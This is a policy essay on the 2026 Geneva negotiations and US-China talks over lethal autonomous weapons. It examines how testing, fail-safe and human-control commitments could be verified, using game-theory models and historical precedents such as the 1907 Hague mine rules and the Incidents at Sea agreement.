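During the March 2026 session, the American delegation objected to the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations called this wording too weak. Some states had argued that the existing law of war did not use the term "control". Pakistan answered that the group should ask whether its safeguards fit this century's problems, whatever words the older law used.

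On 3 September, with a day and a half of the meeting left, the Chair circulated a new draft without an earlier paragraph against states making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, the Chair explained that some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had. Switzerland called the new draft the minimum basis for moving forward. Russia welcomed it as a step in the right direction but wanted more changes, and the United States said the remaining work was mainly on stating the law correctly.

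The next evening the Chair stopped the clock, so the report is dated 4 September although talks ran past midnight. In the last hours the text lost a good deal, including all its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Delegates had added these during 2026, after the December draft, and Mexico had welcomed most of them two days earlier as a foundation for human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for changes to widely supported provisions.

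| December 2025 draft | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Became "control and human judgment", still a requirement |
| A weapon cannot significantly change its mission limits without a human | Still in the text on the last evening |
| Timely deactivation and/or self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Not among the changes the Chair announced on 3 September or the cuts that Human Rights Watch lists |
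| Testing, including realistic simulations | The Chair's later summary keeps the aim of understanding a weapon's effects but does not mention testing |
| States "should" conduct legal reviews | "Must", though Türkiye takes this to mean existing obligations only |
| States "shall refrain" from making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Cut |
| The rules apply to design, development and use | References to design and development cut |
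| Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference to ethics cut |

The best evidence that the clause on mission limits survived is from the final evening, when Türkiye said that paragraph 36(d) "does not preclude autonomous functions" within limits a human has already authorised, according to the United Nations transcript. The deactivation clause may well have survived too, since nobody is on record as objecting to it in the last two days. But the lack of recorded objections is weak evidence, because neither the Chair nor Human Rights Watch was giving a complete list.

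For fail-safes, the most damaging cut may be the removal of the reference to design and development. Officials decide on features such as a second radio receiver when they buy a drone, because a force cannot fit one in flight. A note published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, on a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute event likewise describes procurement as the stage when assurance work takes place and buyers specify how people and machines will interact. States can still choose to design weapons for deactivation, and a duty to have that feature in use would imply that somebody designed it. But without the reference to design and development, a critic has no clause to cite until the weapon is in service.

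The definition of the weapon also changed. The December text defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. In the adopted text, the components need only be "operating together", and the system must be able to find, choose and attack a target with fatal results without an operator intervening. The Chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, but EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) questions this. The old wording covered a component only if the weapon needed it to work, which excluded, for example, a weather station that helps a missile battery. Under the new wording, any sensor or analysis program that could feed targets to an autonomous weapon might count as part of it and need a legal review.

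If that reading is right, the Geneva text covers some targeting software that the Pentagon's directive leaves out. The difference seems unplanned, though EJIL: Talk! says it is unclear whether states intended it.

Before adoption, the Chair recorded two further interpretations. The first is that classification depends on what a system can do, whatever it was built for. A ship's gun meant for shooting down missiles would therefore seem to qualify as an autonomous weapon if it could also kill people without an operator's intervention, whereas American rules exempt many such guns from senior review. The second is that a "specific group of targets" means a group chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system selects which objects in it to attack, the system is still an autonomous weapon. This helps with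 the case of the swarm sent against a tank formation that then scatters. Once the drones are searching for any tank of that model, they are selecting within a category, though it is still hard to say exactly when that began.

States agreed on the report's wording but not on its force. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" creates no new duties, that "control" sets no new legal standard, and that nothing in the report requires a state to share source code or training data. France reminded delegates on 3 September that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the result as non-binding.

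### The November review conference

The experts' report went to the convention's review conference, which meets about every five years and had to decide the next step. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). More than 70 states took that position by the end of the March session, after a group of African states joined, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September. Seventy of those were parties to the convention, or 55 percent of its members. Under a consensus rule, however, a single state's objection can still block negotiations.

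Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. Austria had argued for them at a preparatory meeting in September, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It said that after ten years of discussion, another mandate to deliberate would not resolve what the experts had failed to resolve in their last week. It also warned that separate national approaches could undermine international law.

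Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions because existing law already applied in full. It accepted that human control helps a military comply with that law but wanted each state to choose the form and method. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and wanted the group of experts to remain a place for discussion. China supported developing rules for new technologies within the convention and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate reached by consensus, without committing to either side.

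The United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters. The United States brought the conference a proposal for a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Britain had welcomed the September report and wanted a new mandate that could win broad support.

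On 21 November, after the seven states' proposal failed, the conference gave experts two years to "elaborate" on a possible accord and left open whether it would be legally binding. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that the glass was half full or half empty. Campaigners blamed Russia above all for the softer mandate. Their complaint about speed is fair, because the experts will finish in 2028 at the earliest and a treaty would then need ratification. But the five-year American plan would have taken longer and ruled out a binding result.

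The open legal status helps anyone who wants standards for testing and fail-safes, because experts can spend two years on technical detail without first settling whether it will bind anyone. But they may still avoid the detail, since states that dislike a future treaty have reason to keep its possible contents vague.

### More detailed drafts from outside government

Specialists drafting unofficial standards can be more exact because they don't need to collect 128 signatures. The AutoPractices Project's 2026 toolkit, mentioned earlier for its definition of human agency in relation to stop controls, is among the most detailed of these drafts.

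A test team can measure each part of that definition. For example, it can check whether people can decide in time by comparing how many seconds a crew needs with how many the weapon allows. A crew that needs more time than that fails the test, whatever its government says about judgment or control. "Timely" in the Geneva draft could mean the same thing, but only if someone wrote down the comparison. However, no state has promised to follow the toolkit, and only people with access to the crews and their equipment can apply it.

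UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, wrote scenarios that show autonomous weapons in realistic operations on land, at sea and in the air, with legal questions for each. Delegates could work through some of them in four morning workshops during the last Geneva session, according to UNODA. Scenarios suit this subject because two governments that both accept "control and human judgment" may find that they meant different things by it when they have to say whether a particular drone may continue after it loses its communications link.

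### Could an outsider tell?

People outside the military can check a promise only if it is specific and leaves evidence they can see, and few of these clauses meet either condition.

| Text | Accepted by | On testing | On stopping a weapon | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles, 2021 | All allies, now 32 | Testing and certification throughout a system's life | Ability to disengage or deactivate | No, unless an ally publishes its results |
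| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | "Appropriate and rigorous" testing | Safeguards, with deactivation as an example | Only whether a state has published anything |
| REAIM documents, 2023 to 2026 | About 60 states twice, then 35 | Further discussion of testing protocols (Seoul) | General safeguards against malfunction (Seoul) | No |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Provisional, no state committed | Testing, including realistic simulations | Timely deactivation and/or self-destruct or similar | Partly, from wreckage |
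| Geneva text, September 2026 | 128 parties, as a non-binding text | A weapon's effects can be understood | Deactivation clause not among the reported cuts | At most partly, if that clause survived |
| AutoPractices toolkit, 2026 | No states | Whether people can foresee effects | Whether people have the time and means to act | Only with access to crews and records |

The self-destruct option is the easiest to verify because other people can recover the hardware. If villagers find a drone intact and armed a month after an attack, its self-destruct mechanism either failed or never existed, and an engineer who takes it apart can often tell which. One such drone doesn't prove that the owner broke the promise, since any mechanism sometimes fails, but fifty of the same model would be hard to explain as occasional failures.

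Software leaves less evidence for investigators. Someone examining a burnt-out truck doesn't know the drone's mission limits, so cannot tell whether the drone stayed within them. That information is in the drone's log, if it had one and the log survived. Outsiders depend on governments to publish information about testing, and the Pentagon has recently stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports.

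One clause in the December draft might have produced such evidence. It said states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the law of war. But because the mechanisms are internal, the reports could stay inside the ministry. The clause would also leave out most near misses. If an operator stops a drone just before it hits a bus, nobody has broken the law, so the clause wouldn't require a report, even though the fault that made the drone target it remains in every other drone.

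The mine protocol has a much more exact clause, which allows at most one mine in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. A comparable rule for drones might require a weapon with a working link to stop within five seconds of an order in at least 99 of 100 trials under jamming, and require its owner to publish the results. Outsiders could then see at once whether a state had published, and could compare the figures with how the weapon behaved in war, but they would still have to trust the owner's account of how heavy the jamming was in the trials.

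## Whether militaries would keep such commitments

A state that publishes how quickly its drones stop has chosen to test them and to report the results honestly, and nobody can easily force it to do either. The value of a voluntary norm therefore depends largely on when a military would test fully and fit fail-safes for its own reasons.

### Reasons to test without being forced

Militaries already fit some safeguards whether or not their rivals do. American fuzes need two independent signs of launch before they arm, and Auto GCAS pulls fighters out of dives; both protect American crews. A commander whose automatic gun might shoot down the unit's own helicopters has a similar reason to want the gun tested. Troops may also refuse to use a weapon they distrust. Wood (2023) argues in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that developers who hide faults undermine the trust soldiers need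 before they will use autonomous systems.

Allies also have reason to care whether a military keeps these commitments. In 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet. An air force that flies near another country's automated air defenses wants to know how they identify aircraft, and it can stay out of range until it finds out. That gives a large ally some leverage, though a small country that depends on American protection has much less.

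Accidents can also start wars. Wallin and Reddie recall that in March 2022 an Indian BrahMos missile landed in Pakistan. India called it an accident and nobody died, but observers feared that Pakistan would respond in kind. Months later, while Russia was bombarding Ukraine, a missile of uncertain origin exploded in Przewodów, Poland, and for a time it seemed that NATO might be at war. Both cases show how little a government may know in the first hours after an incident, though neither is evidence about AI. If a state puts poorly tested drones on a tense border and one malfunctions, it has to rely on its rival believing that it was an accident.

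### Reasons to cut corners

An obvious reason militaries might break such commitments is the pressure to act faster. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2021), an advisory body set up by Congress, warned that states might rush untested systems into service as battles came to depend on AI. They might also prefer designs that react faster, which leave people less time to step in.

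Militaries also have a reason to break such commitments because testing is expensive and slow. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and an army that is losing ground now gains little from tests that finish next year.

Militaries that keep their testing secret can skip tests more easily, and they have more trouble getting credit for the tests they do run. The National Security Commission found that Russia and China had published nothing equivalent to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, though this doesn't prove that they don't test. It also noted that Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria. The commission was an American body judging America's rivals, and it wrote before the Pentagon cut its own test office, so the gap between careful and careless militaries may be smaller than it suggested.

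Publicity can also backfire. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line and lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications at once. They got home, and engineers soon fixed the software. Wood asks what the manufacturer would have done if every fault brought demands to cancel the aircraft. It might have kept the jets away from the date line and told nobody. A norm of shaming states for failures in testing could therefore lead them to record fewer failures and end up with worse weapons.

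Another obstacle is the fear that a rival won't reciprocate, though this fear may be stronger than the facts justify. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that policymakers who can't tell how much AI weapons will matter may overestimate their importance to avoid investing too little.

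### A game with two states

A simple game shows when these reasons prevail. Two rival states each choose whether to test a new weapon fully or field it early. If both test, each gets 0. If only one fields early, it gains 3 and the other loses 3. If both field early, the advantages cancel. Any state that fields early also bears an expected loss c from accidents, equal to the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do to that state.

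| One state's payoff | Rival tests | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 0 | -3 |
| It fields early | 3 - c | -c |

If the rival tests, the state gets 0 from testing and 3 - c from fielding early, so testing is better when c is above 3. If the rival fields early, the state gets -3 from testing and -c from fielding early, so the threshold is the same. The state therefore doesn't need to guess what its rival will do.

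With c = 4, a state that fields early against a rival that tests gets -1, so both states test and get 0. With c = 2, it gets 1, so both field early and get -2, although each would have preferred that both test. The second case is a prisoner's dilemma.

When c is above 3, no norm is needed, although states can still help each other by sharing what they know about accidents. When c is below 3, a norm would make both states better off, but they won't keep a bare promise, because each gains by breaking it whatever the other does. Breaking it has to carry a penalty, p, and testing becomes the better choice when c + p > 3. If c = 2, a penalty slightly above 1 is enough. For example, an ally might refuse to connect the weapon to its network, or a foreign buyer might cancel an order.

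The term c includes only the harm that the state itself bears. Suppose fielding a weapon early would cause an expected harm of 5, of which 2 falls on the state's own forces and 3 on foreign civilians. The total exceeds the gain of 3, but the state counts only the 2, so it fields the weapon. Militaries are therefore most likely to test weapons that endanger their own forces, such as a gun that fires near their own aircraft. A norm is most needed for weapons that mainly endanger foreign civilians, such as a drone that attacks vehicles in a foreign town, because militaries are least likely to test those.

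### When reassurance is enough

The game changes if a state loses more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead. Suppose a state that tests while its rival fields early loses 6, because it might lose a war, while the rival still gains 3. Let c be 4.

If the rival tests, testing yields 0 and fielding early yields -1, so the state should test. If the rival fields early, testing yields -6 and fielding early yields -4, so it should field early too. Each state now wants to do whatever the other does. If q is the probability that the rival tests, testing is better when

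-6(1 - q) > -q - 4(1 - q)

which works out to q > 2/3. A state that is 80 percent sure of its rival should test, and one that is only half sure should not.

A voluntary norm can work here without any penalty if it makes each side confident enough that the other will comply. The National Security Commission wanted the nuclear powers to declare that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It accepted that nobody could verify the declarations but thought they would help with "a classic prisoner's dilemma", since states that trust each other have less reason to build risky launch systems. Its reasoning fits this second game better, because in a true prisoner's dilemma a state does best by breaking the promise even if it is certain the other side will keep it.

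Nobody knows which game two real rivals are playing, and the rivals themselves may disagree. A government that sees AI weapons as a route to victory is in the first game, while one that mostly fears being left behind may be in the second.

### What the game leaves out

Real rivals choose repeatedly. Suppose they play the first game every year with c = 2, and each values next year's payoff at d times this year's. A state that cheats gets 1 until the rival notices. After that the rival stops testing too, and both get -2 every year. If the rival notices after k years, cheating doesn't pay when

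dᵏ > 1/3

If a violation is detected after one year, a state has to value next year at more than a third of this year to keep its commitment. If detection takes five years, it has to value next year at more than 80 percent of this year, which a government that expects a war soon won't do. Faster detection can therefore partly replace a penalty.

The model also assumes that the state knows c, but officials usually learn how dangerous a weapon is by testing it, so those who skip the tests are guessing. They may guess low because they get credit now for fielding a weapon early, while a successor may have to explain the accident. The gain from early fielding also varies, though the model fixes it at 3. It is smaller if the untested weapon misses its targets and much larger during an invasion, so a state that tests faithfully in peacetime can rationally stop when war begins.

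States also have options between full testing and no testing. For example, they can field a drone but restrict it to a small area while trials continue, which gives up some of the benefit of early deployment but avoids most of the accidents.

### Why software is hard to inspect

States could detect violations quickly if they could check each other's weapons, but in 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence judged such checks impractical for autonomous weapons. It saw no feasible way for states to show each other whether a weapon is autonomous, because inspectors would need short-notice access to its code, and few governments would let a rival study that code for flaws.

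Even if inspectors had access, a crew could load different software an hour after they left. Inspectors could record the software's hash, a short string that is computed from a file and changes if the file is altered, and later compare it with the hashes of drones picked at random. If a tenth of a large fleet carried different software, a random sample of 29 drones would include at least one of the altered drones 95 percent of the time. But the drone's own computer would report the hash, and a dishonest owner could program it to keep reporting the old one.

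Test results are also sensitive. The most useful safety reports break down failure rates by condition, and an adversary could use that information to fool the weapon.

Nuclear tests were easier to check than software updates, because a large underground explosion shakes instruments in other countries and a software update produces no such signal. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons above 150 kilotons. As Wallin and Reddie describe, the two countries exchanged data on the geology of their test sites, but they still took until 1990 to add seismic monitoring and on-site inspections so that the United States would ratify.

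The National Security Commission suggested that weapons keep records outsiders could authenticate, and that states allow inspections when one suspects another of a violation. Inspectors could then check what a weapon did in a particular attack, which is easier than proving what it could do. This approach suits reusable vehicles, since a single-use drone usually destroys its log. The records could also expose tactics, so states would probably agree to open them only after a serious incident.

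### What rivals can share safely

Short of inspection, states have several things they could show each other.

| What they share | What a rival learns | What it may give away | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test procedures | How thoroughly the owner is supposed to test | Little, if the results stay secret | Write a good procedure and ignore it |
| Incident summaries | That a failure happened, and of what general kind | A weakness, if the summary describes the trigger | Leave incidents out, or call an attack an accident |
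| Observed demonstrations | That one weapon stopped on command that day | Its radio signals, speed and stopping distance | Bring a specially prepared weapon |
| Results from an independent test body | Whether a weapon met a pass mark | Potentially everything, to anyone who spies on the testers | Submit software that differs from the fielded version |

Testing procedures are the safest thing to share first. Wallin and Reddie argue that engineers can often separate how they test a model from how they made it perform well. AI companies already publish safety research while guarding their training data, and Wallin and Reddie think governments could do the same. They also expect the United States to learn from the exchange, because Chinese researchers publish useful work on testing.

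But the separation isn't complete, because a better method for finding a drone's mistakes also helps its maker build one that hits more targets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore suggests that it may be safer for Washington to avoid technical cooperation and concentrate on risk-management protocols and incident reports.

In an incident summary, the owner could report that a recognition fault caused a wrong attack and that it has halted the fleet and replaced the software, without revealing what confused the drone. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a comparable system for nuclear emergencies, with users in more than 150 countries. Incident summaries let neighbours know that a strike was a malfunction and alert others who own similar software. They help only if the sender has a record of admitting embarrassing failures, because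 an attacker would also call a deliberate strike an accident.

Demonstrations are persuasive to watch but provide weak statistical evidence. If a drone obeys all 20 stop orders, observers can rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent, and only for that drone in those conditions. A demonstration could at least show that a stop control exists.

An independent body could run enough trials to draw firmer conclusions. It would also hold a list of every member's weaknesses, so it is hard to imagine China and the United States using the same one. Allies might, since they already share many secrets.

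Narrow exchanges of information can survive bad relations. Wallin and Reddie point out that after the New START nuclear treaty broke down, Russia pledged to keep notifying the United States of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Each side wants its own launches recognised as tests, so neither gains much by stopping.

### The 1907 rules on mines and torpedoes

States have tried to require fail-safes before. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905, both navies used sea mines heavily. Governments meeting at The Hague in 1907 wrote rules for weapons that explode without anyone choosing the target. The text published by the U.S. State Department requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, an anchored one as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo if it misses.

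Hague Convention VIII set a clearer standard for naval mines than most modern promises set for autonomous weapons, because an engineer can test whether a mine is harmless after an hour. But Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war. One reason is that its rules bound the parties only if every country fighting in the war had joined. Navies laid hundreds of thousands of mines in both world wars, and some that broke loose remained dangerous for years.

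The convention also referred specifically to automatic contact mines. Its wording doesn't strictly cover the influence mines that navies adopted later, which react to a ship's magnetic field or sound rather than to contact. A rule today that applied only to neural networks could likewise fail to cover systems that use later techniques.

The effort had some value. Haines concludes that the convention influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice even without a treaty. That influence is hard to see in practice. In March 2022 the Turkish and Romanian navies defused live mines drifting in the Black Sea, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. Those who found the mines could tell that the fail-safes had failed but couldn't readily prove whose mines they were.

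The torpedo rule is easier for a navy to keep than the mine rule. A fleet may have to sail through water it has just fired into, so it has its own reason not to leave live torpedoes there. A navy that mines an enemy's coast and doesn't plan to go there bears much less of the risk from live mines. In the game, c is therefore higher for the torpedo than for the mine.

### Incidents at sea

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships routinely shadowed and harassed each other, and some had collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required their ships to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and not aim guns or missiles at each other in mock attacks. It did not limit what either navy could build. Officers from both navies met every year to review the incidents, mostly out of public view.

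Serious encounters are widely thought to have become less common, although the improvement in relations around 1972 may explain part of the decline. In February 1988, however, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed and where it rejected their right to sail as they did.

The agreement lasted because its requirements were modest and both crews were in danger. A captain also knew at once when the other ship broke the rules and could photograph the violation. Militaries can't detect violations involving software immediately.

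The National Security Commission proposed a similar "international autonomous incidents agreement". It would work best for conduct that the other side can see. States could agree on how far a drone boat must stay from a crewed ship, what signal it shows when nobody is steering, and what it does near a foreign vessel if it loses its communications link. Such rules would not stop a drone from mistaking a farm truck for a tank fifty kilometres inland.

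China and the United States already have a forum where they could discuss such commitments. Their militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how each had followed their joint rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). Those rules have a mixed record. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years. Annual meetings don't remove the advantage a military gains from using dangerous close passes to push a rival out of an area.

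### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents people from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States developed these locks and shared knowledge about them with the Soviet Union. The National Security Commission dates the sharing to the 1970s, while the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, drawing on archival research, dates it to between 1961 and 1963.

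RAND's reasoning is that a country can make itself safer by making a competitor safer. A Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders would have killed Americans, so Washington gained from every lock that Moscow fitted, even without inspectors or a promise in return. Helping also gave Moscow little military advantage, because a lock doesn't increase a bomb's yield or range.

Few AI safeguards are as easy to separate from performance as the locks on nuclear weapons. Software that is better at recognising buses, for example, is usually better at recognising tanks. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence doubted that anyone had yet found an AI equivalent of these locks. Some simpler devices come close, such as a separate receiver that blocks a drone's fuze, or a timer that disarms it. A rival that copied them would gain hardly any firepower, though it might feel safe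 enough to deploy more drones.

Such sharing also depends on people knowing each other. RAND credits earlier contact between experts with making later cooperation possible. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts how American and Chinese nuclear scientists built up such contacts after the political opening of the early 1970s. Official work on nuclear security has since stalled. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, still brings experts together, and in July 2026 it held a meeting outside Beijing with two Chinese organisations (NTI, 2026). The meeting kept up useful contacts, but it was about nuclear security and settled nothing about autonomous weapons.

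### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Switzerland in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported it in their accounts of the meeting, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*. This was real progress from 2021, when the National Security Commission noted that Chinese participants in unofficial talks were reluctant to say that Beijing would make such a commitment. The participants had also discussed military AI safety more generally, which the commission took as a possible sign that China wanted official talks.

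After a summit in September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

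The channel may have little to do with weapons. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The governments would need a similar rule for a drone that fired on a coast guard ship by mistake, and the military would have to be willing to report it.

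Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also described the agreement as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

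A drone that chooses which truck to attack violates the broad version, at least if "involved" means involved in that choice. It doesn't violate the narrow version, because a human ordered the operation and attacking one truck isn't a major operation. The narrow version would allow almost every weapon that either country is known to have.

It isn't clear that China accepted either wording. No written statement from the meeting includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency, which reported that Xi spoke of working together to ensure "that AI remains under human control". The quoted passage doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government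 has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

Even a vague statement by two leaders can give their officials permission to negotiate something more exact. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also complained that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Officials from both countries could work through such scenarios without revealing any code.

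### Voluntary norms or binding law

People who favour voluntary norms mostly argue that such norms are achievable now. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a standing forum in which willing states write test standards and revise them as the technology changes, much as engineers revise internet protocols. Each government would test its own weapons with its own staff, so it could keep the results secret. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would still use a binding agreement to ban AI from nuclear launch decisions. Their forum might also coordinate audits and verify compliance, but it is hard to see how it could do either while members keep their test results secret.

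The National Security Commission opposed a general ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that states couldn't agree on a definition or verify compliance, and that Russia and China would probably sign without intending to comply, so a ban would constrain only law-abiding countries. The last point is also a problem for voluntary norms, because a government that would cheat on a treaty has even less reason to honour a pledge.

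Supporters of a treaty worry that pledges will take its place. A minister who has signed a declaration can claim to have dealt with the problem, and diplomats can spend years refining text that isn't legally binding. Pledges are also easy to drop. The United States launched its own declaration on military AI in 2023 and endorsed the Seoul summit's document in 2024, but declined to sign the one from A Coruña in 2026. Leaving a treaty requires formal notice and usually a waiting period, though five countries have recently left the Mine Ban Treaty.

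Law can also work inside a military, where foreign inspectors can't go. The lawyers who review a new weapon can block it for breaking a binding rule, but not for falling short of a voluntary standard, unless their government has written that standard into its own orders. This is probably the best argument for law where outside checking is so weak, but it depends on commanders listening to their lawyers.

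The history of landmines gives only limited support to the fear that a weaker standard will displace a ban. States agreed on the self-destruct standard in May 1996. Campaigners thought it far too weak, which seems to have spurred them on, and they had a full ban ready for signature by December 1997. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, and the self-destruct standard was binding, so it doesn't show what a purely voluntary one would have done.

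Voluntary rules could come first for drone boats that might collide with a rival's ships, and they might be enough, because an accident would hurt both navies and both would see a breach. When drones hunt targets in foreign towns, the people at risk have no say in the rules and the drones' owner suffers little of the harm, so a pledge is unlikely to change what the owner does. A treaty would change it only if a breach brought a real penalty, such as lost export sales, lost allied support or a prosecution at home.
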